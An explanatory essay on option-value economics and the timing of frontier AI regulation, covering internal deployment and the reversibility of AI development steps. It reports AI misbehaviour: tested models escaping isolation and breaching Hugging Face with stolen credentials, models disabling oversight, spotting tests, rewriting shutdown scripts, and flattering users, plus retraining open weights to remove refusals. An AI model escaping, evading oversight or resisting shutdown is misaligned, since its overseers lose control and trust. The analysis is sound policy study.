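# Irreversibility, Option Value and the Timing of Frontier AI Regulation

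## The decision: bind AI developers now or wait for evidence

Governments have to decide when to place binding obligations on the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. The danger is mainly that people lose control of an AI system and cannot get it back. A government could act now, while researchers still disagree about how large that danger is, or wait for better evidence. Acting too late could cause lasting damage, while acting too early could leave a country stuck with a bad law.

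In the 1970s, environmental economists showed that when a step is irreversible (impossible to undo, or far more costly to undo than to have avoided) and knowledge is improving, holding back has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. They called it quasi-option value. People now apply the same reasoning to AI, both to argue for binding developers immediately and to argue for waiting for evidence.

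### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as newer ones appear. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

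In parts of mathematics and science, these models now do work that had defeated the best specialists. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to prove the 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff have found these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Because her sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can inspect the tests, their accounts are weaker evidence than a published result.

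### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A chatbot that threatens its user is acting against its maker's intentions, but this is not loss of control because the maker can switch it off and retrain it.

Official definitions of loss of control disagree about whether control must be difficult or impossible to regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared a number of definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people might regain control. A bill before the US Senate would count any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which includes many ordinary malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,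 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which nearly matches the definition of irreversible given above. There are already examples of loss of control under the Senate bill's definition but none under the report's, so regulators who adopt different definitions will disagree about what waiting for evidence means.

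Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). Deviations, the lowest level, do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control, the next level, does great damage and can be contained, though this may require enormous sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

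No loss-of-control catastrophe has occurred. The best-known incident that comes close is one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. To test its models' skills, the company had told some of them to attempt advanced computer attacks, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it believed to be highly isolated. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the models found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for the task. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it a warning shot. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that the same skills help defenders, and that a company raising money benefits from stories about how dangerous its models are. The episode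 looks like a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, since it was a break-in at one firm and fell far short of a national emergency.

Nobody can say with confidence how likely something much worse is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. They had seen models disable simulated oversight in laboratory settings, but had also seen AI agents lose track of long tasks. Their evidence stopped in December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and before the models that Mills describes, so their judgment applies to systems that companies have since replaced. Their explanation of why experts disagree is less dated. Experts differ over what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against human intentions, and how much access and authority users will give them.

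Opinions on the risk vary widely. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something equivalent. He stresses that such a figure is a best guess, not a measurement. Other researchers find the catastrophic scenarios implausible because they doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to detect problems in time. The employees Mills spoke to also disagree. Some think the control problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

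### Why the duty would fall on developers

From here on, a "legal duty" means a binding obligation on AI developers. A light duty might require a company to publish a safety plan, while a heavy one would require it to get permission before training or releasing a model. A company's own promises do not count, however detailed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of their contents are voluntary, although California, New York and the European Union have begun to make some such practices compulsory.

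Most people encounter AI through someone who uses it for a particular purpose, such as a bank that scores loan applications. If the scoring is biased, the harm happens at the bank, and a lending law can address it there without regulating the AI developer. Much early AI policy took this approach. In a law review article, Kolt found that American and European proposals mostly addressed immediate harms of this kind and left a gap in the coverage of general-purpose systems, since one such system can underlie thousands of different uses.

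Use-based rules have a more serious problem with loss of control, because the harm might begin before a customer such as a bank uses the model. A developer first trains a model, then usually lets its own staff work with it, and only afterwards sells access. Apollo Research (2025), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, calls the middle stage internal deployment, meaning that the system is available only to the organisation that built it. This stage can last for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which the company had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

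Developers also restrict their models less inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch the training of other models. No customer gets that kind of access. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI agent with such access could sabotage research or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers the company does not control, possibly even during training. A safety test just before public release would come too late to catch this. METR compares the situation to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security applies long before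 anyone has a product.

Neither a rule about lending nor a rule that takes effect on release applies at this stage, because the model has not been released. Kwon and Casper trace the gap to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and so imposes duties at the point of sale. Their clearest example is the same Senate bill. It would forbid companies to deploy a model that has not met the bill's requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company could run a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban. The authorities might not know the model existed, because a system without outside users generates no complaints, press coverage or independent research.

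The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of unreleased models. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release, but this vetting does not cover earlier internal tests. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Keeping future models internal would also put the strongest systems outside any rule that depends on release.

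Moving the duty back to the developer could burden or discourage legitimate research, possibly including safety research, if the rule is badly drafted. Kwon and Casper concede that internal use and research overlap, since a model that helps to write its successor is doing useful work and undergoing development at the same time.

### Two arguments with one form

People who want to bind developers now argue that if AI systems escape human control, nobody may be able to reverse it, and a law passed afterwards would be useless. If the fear turns out to be groundless, they say, the legislature can repeal a law passed now, and the country will have lost some money and time. They conclude that we should restrain development until we know more, because we can then still choose to keep the restraints or lift them.

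People who want to wait start from the same uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which duties would lower the risk. A law written today may target the wrong thing, and laws are hard to repeal. The benefits that a mistaken rule delays, in medicine or research for instance, may be lost permanently. Supporters of waiting argue that it preserves the choice between regulating and not regulating, because the government can still legislate next year, when it will know better what to write.

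Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma" and do not take a side. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Two other arguments often appear alongside this pair and are easy to confuse with it. Tokson defends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who follows that rule would regulate even if no further evidence were ever going to arrive, so the argument doesn't depend on learning. On the other side, Tokson quotes *AI Snake Oil*, a publication sceptical of claims about AI, which holds that the state should not restrict freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns legitimate government, and it would apply even to a law that parliament could easily repeal. The disagreement between these two positions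 is hard to settle with facts.

The arguments from irreversibility are easier to compare because they share a form. Both sides argue that a certain step would close off an option, that better information is coming, and that we should therefore not take the step yet. For one side the step is building and using ever more capable models without restraint, and for the other it is passing the law. A government cannot easily avoid both steps, because restraining development normally takes a strict law. It therefore has to ask which step is harder to reverse, how much it would learn by delaying each, and what it would lose in the meantime. These are partly questions of fact, and the answers may favor one side.

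### Expected value, discounting and updating

Three pieces of standard machinery turn that comparison into something one can calculate.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000, with nothing lost otherwise, is an expected loss of $10. A small chance of an enormous harm can therefore outweigh a near-certain modest loss. The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of that harm, and estimates range from almost nothing to more than 10%.

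Discounting converts future gains and losses into present values by reducing them for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. Discounting matters to the timing of AI law because a developer starts paying for compliance immediately, while the disaster the law is meant to prevent may be years away or never happen.

Updating means revising a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. If the test flags this model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 31%. Among 1,000 such models, the test would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones, so 80 of the 260 flagged models would be dangerous. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to just under 3%.

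The example depends on the quality of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous model that can do this may behave well during testing. If the test flagged only 20% of dangerous models, the same share as of safe ones, the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger would stay at 10% whatever the result.

Even the good test does not change the regulator's estimate on average. A flag raises the estimate from 10% to 31% and a clean result lowers it to 3%, but weighted by how often each result occurs, these average to 10%. The test is worth running only if the regulator would act differently after a flag than after a clean result, and can still do so when the result arrives.

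## How the chance to learn changes an irreversible decision

The theory of quasi-option value grew out of decisions about wild land and forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that in some important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs itself lowers the activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy restricts the activity somewhat.

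Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked on a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have worked from averages in this way, though it may seem irrational.

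### Developing wild land

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the problem in its simplest form. A planner controls a tract of wild land for two periods and can develop it in either one, but nobody can make developed land wild again. The planner knows what development would bring now but not what the land will be worth later. For instance, a plant growing there might turn out to have medical uses. Researchers will settle that question before the second period, and developing the land does not affect what they find.

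In this invented example, leaving the land wild forever is worth zero, and all later amounts are already discounted. Developing now pays 10 at once. Later, the development either pays another 100, with probability 0.8, if the land turns out to be ordinary, or causes a loss of 300, with probability 0.2, if it has destroyed something valuable. The expected value of developing now is 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30, which is above zero, so the project passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

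A planner who waits loses the first 10. If the planner learns nothing while waiting, the gamble is the same as before and is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If the planner learns whether the land is ordinary or valuable, they can develop it only if it is ordinary, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80.

| Plan | Land is ordinary (0.8) | Land is valuable (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 110 | −290 | 30 |
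| Wait, learn nothing, develop later | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The best plan is to wait, even though developing now has a positive expected value.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, examined what exactly the extra value of holding back consists of. Quasi-option value is the value of holding back when the planner can use later information, minus the value of holding back when the planner cannot. Here it is 80 − 20 = 60. In symbols, let R be the uncertain later payoff from development, and E[ ] an expected value. Then

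quasi-option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0).

In the first term, the planner sees R and then picks the better of developing and not developing, whereas in the second the planner must choose using only the average of R. The difference is never negative, because a planner with information can ignore it. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The difference is zero when no possible finding would change the decision.

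If later development looks worthwhile on average, developing now is worth the immediate gain plus E[R], and waiting is worth E[R] plus the quasi-option value. The planner should therefore develop now only if the immediate gain is larger than the quasi-option value. In the example, the immediate gain is 10 and the quasi-option value is 60, so the planner should wait.

The 60 is the expected loss that the planner avoids by waiting, 0.2 × 300, and it does not depend on the size of the good outcome. If ordinary land yielded 1,000 later instead of 100, developing now would have an expected value of 750, but the planner should still wait, because waiting would be worth 800. The planner who waits gives up only the first 10 and can still collect the 1,000 afterwards. If delay also reduced the later benefit, that loss would count against waiting, and with a large benefit it could easily exceed 60.

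This result holds even if the planner does not dislike risk. Every figure above is an expected value, so a planner who was indifferent between a certain 20 and a gamble worth 20 on average would also wait. Waiting is better here because it allows a better decision. A planner who disliked risk would have a further reason to avoid the gamble.

Fisher and Hanemann also applied the idea to a partly real case. In the 1970s, researchers in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a wild perennial relative of corn, which breeders hoped to turn into a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann asked what it would have been worth to keep that land wild before anyone knew of the plant. They assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit, and put its expected future benefit at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion.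 Although the expected future benefit of development was about four times that of preservation, a planner should have developed the land at once only if the immediate benefit of doing so was at least $0.328 billion more than that of preserving it. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that this result depends on the probabilities they assumed.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. The same chapter warns against counting quasi-option value as another benefit of the forest, alongside timber and tourism. Quasi-option value is the gain from making decisions in a better order, and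 a planner who has already compared all the plans in the table does not need to calculate it.

### Other quantities with similar names

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something else. The older idea concerns people who dislike risk. Someone who might want to visit Yellowstone National Park may be willing to pay now to keep that possibility open. Option value in the older sense is what they would pay now minus the average benefit they expect. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that it can be positive or negative, depending partly on how the park's value to the visitor changes with the visitor's income. It exists even if nobody will learn anything, whereas quasi-option value disappears without learning and is never negative.

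The value of information is a closer relative. It is what the planner gains from learning when free to choose the best plan both with and without it. Write A for the value of acting now, N for waiting without learning and L for waiting with learning. Then

value of information = max(A, L) − max(A, N).

In the example, the unconditional value of information is 80 − 30 = 50, because a planner who expected to learn nothing would develop now and get 30. Quasi-option value is higher, at 80 − 20 = 60, because it compares two planners who both wait, and waiting is worth only 20 to the one who expects to learn nothing. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a conditional value of information, which is always at least as large as the unconditional one. A planner should therefore pay at most 50, not 60, for a study that would settle the question.

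Real options come from the theory of business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the observation that most investment spending is a sunk cost but that firms can usually delay it. An opportunity to invest then resembles a financial option, a right to buy something at a set price without any obligation to do so. In their 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck valued the chance to postpone by comparing a firm that can wait and learn with a firm that must invest now or never:

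Dixit-Pindyck value = max(A, L) − max(A, 0).

In the wild-land example, this is 80 − 30 = 50, which equals the value of information only because acting now is the best plan for a planner who can't learn. Suppose that developing now brought an immediate loss of 40 instead of a gain of 10, perhaps because building costs were about to fall. Acting now would then be worth −20, and the values of the other plans wouldn't change. Quasi-option value and the value of information would both be 60, and the Dixit-Pindyck value would be 80.

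Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value were the same thing, which would have let environmental economists use the large literature on financial options. Mensink and Requate found an error in the argument in 2005, and Fisher conceded the point. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts the dispute and compares the two values using Dixit and Pindyck's own example. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, waiting a year and building regardless is worth 545, and waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain from this last option over building now, 773 − 600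 = 173, and the quasi-option value is its gain over waiting and building regardless, 773 − 545, or about 227.

The difference matters to anyone who uses one of these values as a hurdle. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that going ahead whenever a project's expected value exceeds its quasi-option value lets some projects through too early. The expected value of acting now has to exceed the sum of quasi-option value and what the paper calls simple option value, which is the worth of being able to do the project later even without learning anything. Suppose the immediate gain from developing the land were 50. Acting now would be worth 70, which is more than the quasi-option value of 60, but the right hurdle is 80 because the simple option value adds another 20. Waiting would be worth that 80, so it would be better to wait. The rule for the Dixit-Pindyck value is simply to wait if it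 is above zero.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

The planner in the example could only develop all of the land or none of it. For all-or-nothing choices like this, the irreversibility effect holds, meaning that the prospect of learning can change the best decision from developing now to waiting, but never the reverse. Epstein (1980) proves this in a few lines in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better information can help only a planner who still has a choice to make, so it raises the value of waiting and does not change the value of developing all the land now.

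Most policies also involve choosing how much to do. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. One difficulty is that quasi-option value measures the total gain from learning if the planner develops nothing, while a planner choosing between 30% and 40% needs to know how the prospect of learning affects the case for developing the next acre. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) reports that Hanemann considered the concept not well defined in this setting. It proposes a second quantity, the "quasi-option tax", which is the charge per acre that would lead a planner who ignores learning to develop the right amount. The tax equals the expected later loss from the last acre developed, counting only the outcomes in which the planner would want that acre back.

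Graham-Tomasi then shows that the effect holds in one broad case. If each extra acre of either kind brings less benefit than the one before, and the benefits of the two periods add up, a planner who expects to learn develops no more land in the first period than one who does not. He develops strictly less if there is a real chance of learning that he has developed too much.

Epstein's theorem covers the general case. Let x be the size of the early commitment and p the planner's probabilities for the possible states of the world at the time of the later choice. Let J(x, p) be the best expected result the planner can then achieve, counting both periods, and let Jₓ be the change in J from one more unit of x. Better information spreads the planner's later beliefs out, so that they end up closer to certainty in one direction or the other, while their average stays the same. What matters is what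 this spreading does to the average of Jₓ:

- If Jₓ is concave in p (its graph bends downward), spreading the beliefs lowers its average. An extra unit of early commitment becomes less attractive, and the planner commits less.
- If Jₓ is convex in p (its graph bends upward), spreading the beliefs raises its average, and the planner commits more.
- If Jₓ is neither, the answer depends on what kind of information is coming.

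Epstein's first application is a planner who can pave over farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Building one more mile of highway early changes nothing in the later period if the planner would want that mile then anyway, but it causes a loss if the planner would rather have the farmland. The later effect is therefore the smaller of zero and the mile's expected worth, min(0, E[worth]). This is concave in the probabilities, so better information reduces early paving, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect.

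In a later application, to saving, the prospect of learning more does not always lead people to do less of what they can't undo. A person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will later decide how much to put into an investment with an uncertain return. Spending is the irreversible step, because the money can't be recovered. The effect of better information about the return depends on the person's relative risk aversion, α = −w·u″(w)/u′(w), where u(w) is their utility from wealth w. This measures how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls as the person gets richer. Better information raises saving if α is below 1, lowers it if α is above 1 and has no effect if α equals 1.

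Information makes saved money more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the person better off in the future on average, which is a reason to spend more today. Suppose the later investment is equally likely to double or halve the money, and leave out interest and discounting. With α = 0.5, the person saves 68.0% of their wealth if they will learn nothing about the return and 68.6% if they will learn it in time. With α = 2, they save 67.9% without the information and 67.6% with it. The effect reverses, but in this example it is small in both cases.

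Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, conclude that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The exception they stress is a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. In Epstein's savings problem this elasticity is 1/α, so it is low when α is high.

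### Costly to reverse and impossible to reverse

The farmland and the savings differ in how the early choice affects the later period. Paving removes an option and otherwise leaves later benefits alone. Spending makes the person poorer whatever they decide to do next. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, trace the classical result to this difference. If s is the unknown state of the world and y the later choice, Arrow, Fisher and Henry in effect worked with

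payoff = u(x, s) + v(y, s), where y cannot be less than x.

The early choice x does not appear in the later benefit v and affects the later period only by setting a minimum for y. With this structure, the prospect of better information is always a reason to choose a smaller x.

A strict floor amounts to an infinite cost of going back. Salanié and Treich replace it with a cost c(x, y) that rises smoothly the further the planner moves from the early choice, and find that the effect no longer holds in general. In one of their examples the cost depends only on the size of the change, and the later payoff is proportional to y:

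payoff = u(x, s) + y·s − c(y − x).

Here learning has no effect on the early choice. Once the news arrives, the planner decides how far to move, and the best distance is the same from every starting point, so there is no reason to start lower to prepare for bad news. This is true however expensive the change is, as long as there is no absolute limit on how far the planner can move. Learning affects the early choice only if that choice changes what the planner can do afterwards or how much the next adjustment costs, and showing that going back would be expensive doesn't establish this.

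Greenhouse gases are a harder case because emissions build up. Salanié and Treich list Kolstad (1996), Ulph and Ulph (1997), and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) among the models in which today's choice directly changes tomorrow's payoff, so we need Epstein's condition to determine how learning affects today's choice. A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let x be emissions now and y emissions later, neither of which can be negative because nobody can remove the gas. Emitting brings a benefit of x − x²/2 now and y − y²/2 later. The accumulated gas then does damage of s(x + y)²/2, where s is either 0 or 2 with equal probability.

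A planner who will learn nothing about s emits 1/3 in each period. A planner who will learn s before choosing y emits 1/2 in the first period, then emits freely if the gas proves harmless and stops if it proves harmful. The prospect of learning increases early emissions, even though they are irreversible and the damage is uncertain.

Unlike in the wild land case, a planner who gets bad news here wants to stop emitting but does not want to remove gas already in the air, so the limit on going back never binds. If the limit already binds on a planner who learns nothing, who would like to make y negative but has to settle for zero, then learning can only lower early emissions. An extra unit of x does later harm of E[s·(x + y)], which equals E[s]·x without learning because y is zero. A planner who learns will sometimes choose a y above zero, which makes the harm at least as large. Irreversibility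 therefore gives a planner who expects to learn a reason to emit less early on only if the planner might later want to undo those emissions.

The curvature of utility, the subject of the paper by Gollier, Jullien and Treich, matters here for the same reason it mattered to the saver. Suppose that early emissions reduce the resources left for the future from w to w − kx. Later the planner chooses how much y of some further activity to allow, at a return r per unit that may prove positive or negative:

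payoff = u(x) + v(w − kx + y·r).

If v has constant relative risk aversion α, better information lowers early emissions when α is below 1 and raises them when α is above 1. For this family of functions, economists also write α < 1 as P > 2A, where A = −v″/v′ measures risk aversion and P = −v‴/v″ measures prudence, the tendency to set more aside when the future is uncertain. A planner who expects better information also expects to manage the future better and, if α is above 1, will use some of that improvement to emit more today.

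So risk aversion, which plays no part in the basic result, can overturn it once the early choice affects how well off people will be later. This limits what either side of the debate over frontier AI can conclude from the theory. The prospect of learning favours waiting, under very general conditions, when the decision is a yes-or-no step that nobody can undo. But when the decision is how fast to expand a technology's use or how strict to make a rule, the same prospect may favour a larger first step, and finding out whether it does requires a model of the particular case.

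### What an application has to establish

Anyone who uses this argument has to show that the step is irreversible. Mäler points out that if people can reverse a decision completely and at no cost, they can leave future learning out of the analysis. If reversal is possible but costly, waiting is better only when the cost is above a threshold, which depends on the other numbers. Suppose the planner in the wild-land example could restore the land at a cost of C after learning that it was valuable, in time to avoid the loss of 300. Developing now would then be worth 10 + 80 − 0.2 × C, which beats waiting whenever C is below 50. The planner should therefore develop now, and restore the land if necessary, even if restoration would cost nearly five times the immediate gain.

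Both acting and waiting may also involve irreversible steps. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, but if they wait, they permanently lose the chance to prevent the warming that happens in the meantime. Each side of such a dispute can point to a quasi-option value (laws have sunk costs too), and under the theory, the better plan is the one worth more after counting both.

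The uncertainty matters only if some possible finding would change the decision. If the chance that the land is valuable were below 1 in 30, the expected loss would be smaller than the immediate gain of 10, and the planner should develop now even though perfect information was coming. If the planner were nearly sure that the land was valuable, there would be little point in waiting for confirmation before protecting it.

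The information also has to be good enough to justify waiting. Suppose the planner learns only the result of the test described earlier, which flags 80% of bad cases and 20% of good ones. The planner would then develop only after a clean result. Waiting would be worth 52, still more than the 30 from developing now, and the quasi-option value would fall from 60 to 32. If the test caught only 40% of bad cases, with the same rate of false alarms, waiting would be worth 28 and the planner should develop at once. The OECD chapter makes the same point, that delay gains nothing, about ignorance that no research can resolve.

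The original models also assume that information arrives on its own. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption very important. It fits their case because botanists can study a plant without anyone building on its habitat. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies genetically modified crops under the opposite assumption, that only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and finds that the irreversibility effect can then disappear.

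Finally, the planner must still have a choice when the information arrives. In the example, nobody else can develop the land in the meantime. Suppose instead that another party might develop it while the planner waits, which would leave the planner with the later gamble, worth 20, but not the first 10. If the chance of this is 50%, waiting is worth 50 and is still the better plan. If the chance is above about 83%, waiting is worth less than the 30 from developing now, because the planner gives up a sure gain of 10 for information that will probably come too late to use.

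## Which steps in AI development cannot be undone

People who argue about AI call many things irreversible, from publishing a research result to human extinction. Lawyers had already encountered this loose use of the word in environmental policy. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the economics of option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should accept a burden now, often a precaution or a delay rather than a monetary cost, to keep the option of preventing it later.

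Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, raises the objection to his own principle that every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have that oil during those years. If "irreversible" is read this literally, the principle would count equally against releasing an AI model and against holding it back.

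Sunstein thinks environmentalists use "irreversible" in one of two narrower senses. In the first, which is the economists' sense, a step is irreversible if it removes an option that people might want later, when they know more. In the second, a step is irreversible if it destroys something unique, such as a species. Money cannot make up for that kind of loss, but people still trade unique things against others, so they are not infinitely valuable.

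Irreversibility alone does not justify a precaution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but preventing that loss requires no special principle. Sunstein adds that the harm must also be serious. Whether a harm is reversible depends on time as well as cost. *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI governance, calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when nobody can restore an equivalent state of affairs within a period that is useful to governments.

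### Seven steps compared

Applied to AI, the definition separates steps that the public debate often runs together. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Step | What reversal would take | Who could do it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Making everyone forget it | Nobody | Never |
| Training a model | Deleting every copy of the weights | The developer | Hours, unless someone has taken a copy |
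| Using it internally | Cutting off its access and checking its work | The developer | Minutes to stop it, weeks or more to check |
| Offering it as a hosted service | Switching it off or restoring an older version | The developer | Hours or days |
| Releasing its weights | Deleting every downloaded copy | Nobody | Never |
| Making an economy depend on it | Rebuilding older systems and skills | Many firms and public bodies | Years |
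| Losing control of it | Finding and stopping every running copy | Governments, perhaps | Unknown, possibly never |

A company that discovers a better way of training models can keep it secret for a while, but once the method is published, nobody can make it secret again. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to help protect such techniques as well as model weights, and that protection has to come before a leak. Someone who has read about a method still needs chips, data and a great deal of money to build a leading system with it, so governments can intervene at several points after publication.

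Training, by contrast, can usually be undone. The company cannot recover the money it spent, but society loses nothing if the company deletes the model afterwards. The main exception is theft, because the developer cannot delete a thief's copy. Anthropic recently acted on this concern. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). No incident had prompted the delay.

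A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may also be reluctant to delete it. Sunstein recounts a case about a development in a pristine area, in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built. Breyer therefore thought courts should sometimes stop work until officials had studied its environmental effects. Similarly, a duty to assess a model's danger probably has more influence before training than after.

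Once staff begin to use the model, the developer can still stop it in minutes, but undoing its work is harder. If the model has altered research code or helped to train a successor, somebody has to find those changes and decide what to keep. The more access the model had, the harder this is. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may apply to internal use, even if the company never releases the model to the public.

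### A service can be withdrawn, but weights cannot

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that this lets the developer watch how people use the model after launch, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that somebody downloads.

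*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which stopped the harm from continuing but did not undo any harm that users had already suffered. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had released the weights for anyone to download, and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Removing the files from a website makes a model harder to find but does not delete the copies people already have.

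Users who download a model can also switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of text models. They conclude that developers can at best make such tampering take more work.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models, published a policy on December 3 that requires one approval for a hosted service and another for releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that when DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it will test the model without the hosted service's safeguards, since these do not come with the weights. About a week before the policy was published, the evaluator Concordia AI reported that one DeepSeek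 model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, but it adds little danger if equally capable models are already available for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's checks on gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, but other open models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. OpenAI's release therefore added little to that particular risk, even though it was permanent.

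Keeping weights closed can also hinder safety research. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's earlier R1 model let independent researchers study the safety of a system near the frontier. One compromise is staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and monitors the effects. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering intermediate stages, such as access for selected researchers, because nobody can revoke a full release.

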